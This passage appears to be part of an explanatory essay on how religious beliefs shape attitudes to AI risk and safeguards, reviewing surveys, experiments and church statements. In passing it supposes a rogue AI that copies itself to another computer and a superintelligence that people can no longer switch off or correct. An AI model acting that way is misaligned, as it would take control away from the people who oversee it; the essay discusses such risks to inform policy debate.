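Ruth and Leila could campaign for the same two-year pause and not notice that they disagree until the government had to decide how it should end. Ruth would want it to end once independent tests showed that the risk was below 1 in a million. Leila would regard that as permission to do something that is wrong even when it is done safely.

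## Do religious beliefs change what people want done about AI?

Ruth and Leila could hold their views with or without a religion, but churches are becoming part of the politics of AI. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in South Carolina. Hutchinson turned to the Book of Revelation, explained how AI fits into the end times and warned that "AI wants to be God". He told Higgins that in about 50 years of preaching he has never heard as much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy.

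Hutchinson's congregation has about 150 members, so we can't generalize from it to all believers. We also can't infer what people want done from their fear alone. A frightened congregation could call for a ban, or it could decide that prophecy is coming true and no safeguard will help.

### Are religious people more afraid of AI?

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys in which more religious people tended to have more negative attitudes to AI. The first measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second asked 411 religious Americans how much they saw AI as a threat, and examined three possible reasons: their views on moral progress, their belief that God created people in his image, and their aversion to "playing God". Social identity and moral attitudes to interfering with nature may explain part of the link, according to the study.

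Aversion to playing God is the most relevant of these to safeguards. Someone who thinks people have no right to create a mind may, like Leila, object even to a system that proves safe. But others who talk about "playing God" may have a practical worry that people are meddling with something they don't understand, and better understanding would ease that worry.

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, also found that religious people in the United States and around the world were less favorable to automation than nonreligious people. The gap remained after they controlled for attitudes toward science. They point out that it could arise because religious people feel more threatened by automation, or because people who like automation become less religious.

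Religious people are not more fearful of AI in every survey. Fel and Kozak (2025), of the Catholic University of Lublin, found that Christians had moderate feelings about AI, slightly more positive than negative, while nonbelievers had the most varied and intense feelings. The studies used different questions and populations, so a single worldwide link between religion and fear of AI may not exist.

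### Asking a feared machine for advice

In the United States, religious people also seem more willing to ask AI for moral advice. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. They asked how often people sought moral advice from a chatbot, on a scale from "never" to "once a day or more". People who called themselves more religious, or who prayed and attended services more often, tended to seek it more often.

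Zheng and colleagues then looked for traits that could explain this. The most important was a general habit of seeking moral advice. Religious people also tended to make more use of 13 other sources that had nothing to do with AI or religion. The second was a belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral matters. Each survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show which came first. People may come to see a chatbot as an authority because they often ask it for advice.

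The correlation also doesn't imply that many people rely on chatbots. It would be positive even if religious people asked a chatbot for moral advice twice a year and nonreligious people asked once. Church Times reports that in a Pew survey of 5,023 Americans, 73% said AI should play no role at all in advising people about their faith.

Fear and deference can coexist because they concern different things. A person may fear what AI will do to the world in ten years and still want its help tonight with a difficult letter. Both attitudes can also come from the belief that AI knows far more than people do, since such an AI would be worth consulting and hard to control.

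The fearful believers and the ones who ask for advice may also be mostly different people, since the studies of fear and the study of advice had separate samples. Polls by Barna Group, a Christian research company, come closer to measuring both in the same people. Christian Daily International's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports that both groups have this worry but use AI anyway. According to Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds*, 83% of practicing Christians and 74% of all American adults share the pastors' concern. Yet Mbah's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* reports that most pastors don't want AI to avoid difficult theological questions altogether. Their attitude is similar to an engineer's, in that they use the tool but expect errors.

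Fearing AI in general while trusting it in each particular case could weaken any safeguard that depends on human judgement. A hospital might require a doctor to approve everything its AI recommends. A doctor with both attitudes would approve nearly every recommendation, so the requirement would catch few mistakes.

### Does thinking about God increase trust in AI?

To test cause and effect, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright prompted some participants to think about God, then offered recommendations from either a person or an AI. Their eight experiments, published in 2023, involved 2,462 people and choices ranging from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures. People who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider the AI's recommendation.

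Karataş and Cutright propose that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advice. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that religious participants tended to consult both other people and AI more. Both could be right, because being religious is a lasting trait, while being reminded of God is a passing state.

In 2024 Don Moore, Juliana Schroeder and colleagues challenged the finding in the journal that had published it, in a paper titled *Does Thinking About God Increase Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making?* Other researchers have had mixed results when repeating experiments that use brief reminders of religion to change behavior. Even if the effect is real, following an AI's advice about a mutual fund doesn't show that people would trust a superintelligence without an off switch.

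### Who is in control of the future?

Belief in God could also affect how urgent a danger seems. *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, the researchers' own summary, describes a climate change experiment with over 3,300 American adults. One group read an invented article reporting that religious scholars agree God, not humanity, controls the Earth's future. A second group read a nearly identical article saying the reverse, and a third read nothing.

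People who read that God was in control were less likely to consider climate change a major problem, or to want policies to address it, than people who read that humans were in control. They were also less likely to request information about it from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. But the gap came more from the message about human control raising concern than from the message about God lowering it.

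The experiment tested more than wording, because the articles made opposite claims about who controls the future. People who believed the first article had a reason to worry less. The same researchers found a similar pattern in a survey of more than 5,300 Americans. The more people agreed that God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth, the less they worried about climate change, even after the researchers accounted for politics and other religious beliefs.

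The result would carry over to AI only if people believed God would prevent an AI catastrophe, and many might. Tim Walberg, a Republican congressman, said of climate change in 2017 that if there is a real problem, God "can take care of it", and the same reasoning would apply equally well to a superintelligence. But some Christians expect God to let the world end, and those who, like Hutchinson, find AI in Revelation may see an AI disaster as part of God's plan. They could be very worried about AI and still see no point in safeguards, because they believe people can't prevent what has been prophesied.

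The belief would also have to cover the harms that a given safeguard is meant to address. William Wolfe, a conservative Baptist activist whom the researchers quote, relies on God's promise never to destroy the Earth again. That promise doesn't rule out a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, just as it didn't rule out two world wars. Someone who trusts the promise completely still has a reason to want paper records and well-tested software.

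Believing that God would prevent human extinction should make little difference to what people do about the risk unless they are almost certain of it. Suppose Miriam thinks there is a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity if God did nothing, and she is 90% sure that God would step in. Her estimate of the risk is then 1%, which is still high enough to justify safeguards. She could dismiss them only if she were far surer that God would step in, or if she thought that taking precautions showed a lack of faith.

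Politics may matter too, because American views on climate change follow party lines closely and a message that God is in control may remind people of their party loyalties. Concern about AI follows party lines less closely, so the same message might have a smaller effect. Nobody appears to have tested the message with AI.

Some believers doubt that superintelligence is coming. David Watts, a biophysicist interviewed in Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* (September 2026), calls its inevitability a myth "based upon a materialist worldview". The reasoning is that if only God can make a mind, engineers won't make one by accident. But The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organization, accepts that AI's outputs may already exceed any individual's in several respects, while denying that AI has consciousness, moral agency or the image of God. Someone who holds that view can worry about superintelligence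 as much as an atheist does.

### Do people think AI is beyond the laws of nature?

Jackson and colleagues studied the belief that AI can do what nature doesn't allow, which might make safeguards look useless. They randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in AI or three in other sciences, with passages matched for length and field. In one pair, the AI passage was about ChatGPT, and the science passage was about a brain region that helps people produce sign language. Participants rated how closely they associated each advance with the laws of nature, and whether it increased or decreased their religious conviction.

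People rated the AI advances as equally impressive but associated them 1.56 points less with the laws of nature. They also reported 0.71 points less religious conviction after reading about AI. The difference in conviction was 1.05 points among religious participants, while the 0.19-point difference among the others was too small to distinguish from chance. In a statistical model, the ratings for laws of nature accounted for the whole difference in conviction.

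Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that being associated with the laws of nature isn't the same as being bound by them. They avoided asking directly whether AI was like a god because the question might have influenced people's answers about religion. Comparing ChatGPT with a study of the brain is also a problem, because the study discovers something about nature and ChatGPT is a company's product. People might associate ChatGPT less with the laws of nature for that reason, yet still believe it obeys physics as strictly as any other machine. Another invention, such as a new kind of bridge, would have been a better comparison.

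In a smaller study by the same team, 76 business executives were more inclined after a day-long seminar on AI to say that automation lets humans "break" laws of nature and gives them superhuman abilities. They attributed this power to people who use AI, not to AI acting alone. This suggests another reading, that someone who sees AI this way may feel more in control after learning about it and less in need of an off switch.

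### Is the danger that people will worship AI?

Technologists who picture AI as a god usually mean that it will be extremely powerful. Many Christian writers use similar words for a different danger. In *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), the New Testament scholar James McGrath says his big concern is that people "will treat the work of their hands as divine", not that AI will become sentient and rebel. An idol can do harm without any power of its own, because of what people do for it and what they stop doing for themselves.

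Several religious traditions warn against treating AI as a god. A commentary in National Catholic Reporter calls a godlike AI hypothetical for now and suggests that the greatest threat may be more and more people treating AI as godlike. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document from January 2025, warns that AI may be more seductive than older idols, which had mouths but couldn't speak. Christianity Today (2025) compares artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) to the golden calf of Exodus. The Israelites made the calf when Moses was slow to return from the mountain, because they preferred a god they could see and control.

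In that story, the calf appealed to people because it seemed controllable, whereas the usual fear about superintelligence is that people won't be able to control it. Proof that an AI is reliable and obedient would therefore make it a more tempting idol. An engineer who makes a chatbot's advice more accurate reduces the risk of bad advice but, from McGrath's point of view, may increase the risk that people will idolize the chatbot.

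McGrath's concern and the fear of rogue AI could both be justified. People who revere a system are less likely to notice its mistakes and may hesitate to switch it off. Zheng and colleagues' finding about perceived authority gives this some support, though consulting a chatbot as one adviser among many is very different from worshipping it. McGrath's objection is weakest as a reason to ignore rogue AI, because a system can copy itself to another computer whether or not anyone reveres it.

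### Theology as a source of ideas about alignment

In *Religion, the constitutional tradition, and AI alignment*, Su (2026) argues that people misunderstand alignment if they treat it as purely technical. AI researchers talk about extinction and salvation, and at one workshop Su heard someone describe the ideal superintelligence as a bodhisattva, a being of boundless wisdom that acts for the welfare of all. Su argues that theologians have long worked on the central question of how to bind a powerful being and make it reliably good. Waldman concludes from this resemblance that alignment has no solution, but Su thinks the older tradition has something to offer.

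Su takes from the historian David Noble the lesson that movements expecting a perfect new age tend to bypass ordinary procedures, because they think institutions belong to the fallen present. This is a useful warning about AI companies, because to leaders who believe superintelligence will soon cure every disease, a six-month safety review looks like six months of needless deaths. People who expect imminent extinction can also be tempted to skip procedures, although the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would need institutions such as treaties and inspectors.

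Su also cites the writer Erik Davis, who argues that technical culture gives a small group of insiders the authority to interpret events. The same problem appears in safety cases when companies withhold the evidence that outside reviewers found most informative. Religious and legal traditions have long experience of deciding who may judge a powerful body and who can overrule it, though a theologian can't say whether a model will behave well after its tests.

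Institutions like these can restrain an AI company, but they would restrain a superintelligence only if people could still correct it, so somebody also has to solve the technical problem of keeping it correctable.

### What religious bodies ask for

Most official statements are milder than Hutchinson's sermon. When Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical in May 2026, he thanked Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, for coming and accepted an invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*). His words to an AI developer suggest that he does not think all such work is forbidden.

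Religious statements rarely mention testing before release explicitly. The Vatican wants binding international guardrails, according to The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026). These could include compulsory tests, but the Vatican leaves the details to governments. In a 2023 resolution, the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, asked leaders in industry and government to develop and regulate AI with the utmost care and urged Christians to avoid both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection".

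Religious bodies are more specific about human control, especially of weapons. OSV News (2026), a Catholic news service, reports that Leo had heard troubling accounts of weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively", and said that AI must be disarmed. His predecessor, Francis, called in 2024 for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In 2019 the Southern Baptists' ethics commission published principles requiring human oversight or review of any lethal action by AI. Francis's rule forbids a kind of weapon that the Baptist one permits under supervision, but an army that kept a person in charge of every strike could satisfy both.

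Christian writers tend to doubt that training will give AI good values. The Gospel Coalition argues that AI amplifies human brokenness because it learns prejudice and deception from what people have written. Many of the AI professionals whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed also blamed the data. A National Catholic Reporter commentary, which asks whether the pope should bless a "Motherbot", is also skeptical of building an AI with maternal feelings for people, an idea it links to Geoffrey Hinton.

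Resilience is the safeguard that best fits the fear of idolatry, though few religious writers use the word. Schools and congregations can teach people to question a machine's answers and to keep asking each other for advice, whereas an off switch will not stop people from revering the machine. John Wyatt, a scientist interviewed by Evangelicals Now, gives a more practical reason for resilience. He thinks talk of human extinction is overblown but expects that malicious people with powerful AI could do catastrophic damage to computer systems.

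Proposals to slow AI can target its development or its adoption. Reuters' *Pope Leo urges world to 'slow down' on AI* (2026) reports that Leo urged governments to slow development, whereas the encyclical refers to slower adoption. Slower adoption by hospitals and armies would do more for workers and patients, but companies could still train stronger models. A pause in training would therefore do more about superintelligence, even though hospitals could keep installing existing models.

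Gavin Merrifield, who leads the British group Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now that he is "a little cynical" about AI companies that begin calling for caution just as their share prices look shaky. That concern is a reason to let someone other than the companies set the terms of a pause.

These statements offer little support for a general ban on AI. The Christian scientists and thinkers in Evangelicals Now's article disagreed about extinction but agreed that simply rejecting AI isn't the answer, including two who compared AI to the Tower of Babel. Some religious leaders do oppose superintelligence. In 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump supporting powerful AI tools that could help cure diseases, but opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Like Ruth, they could change their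 minds if somebody learned how to control such machines. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, which would also be conditional.
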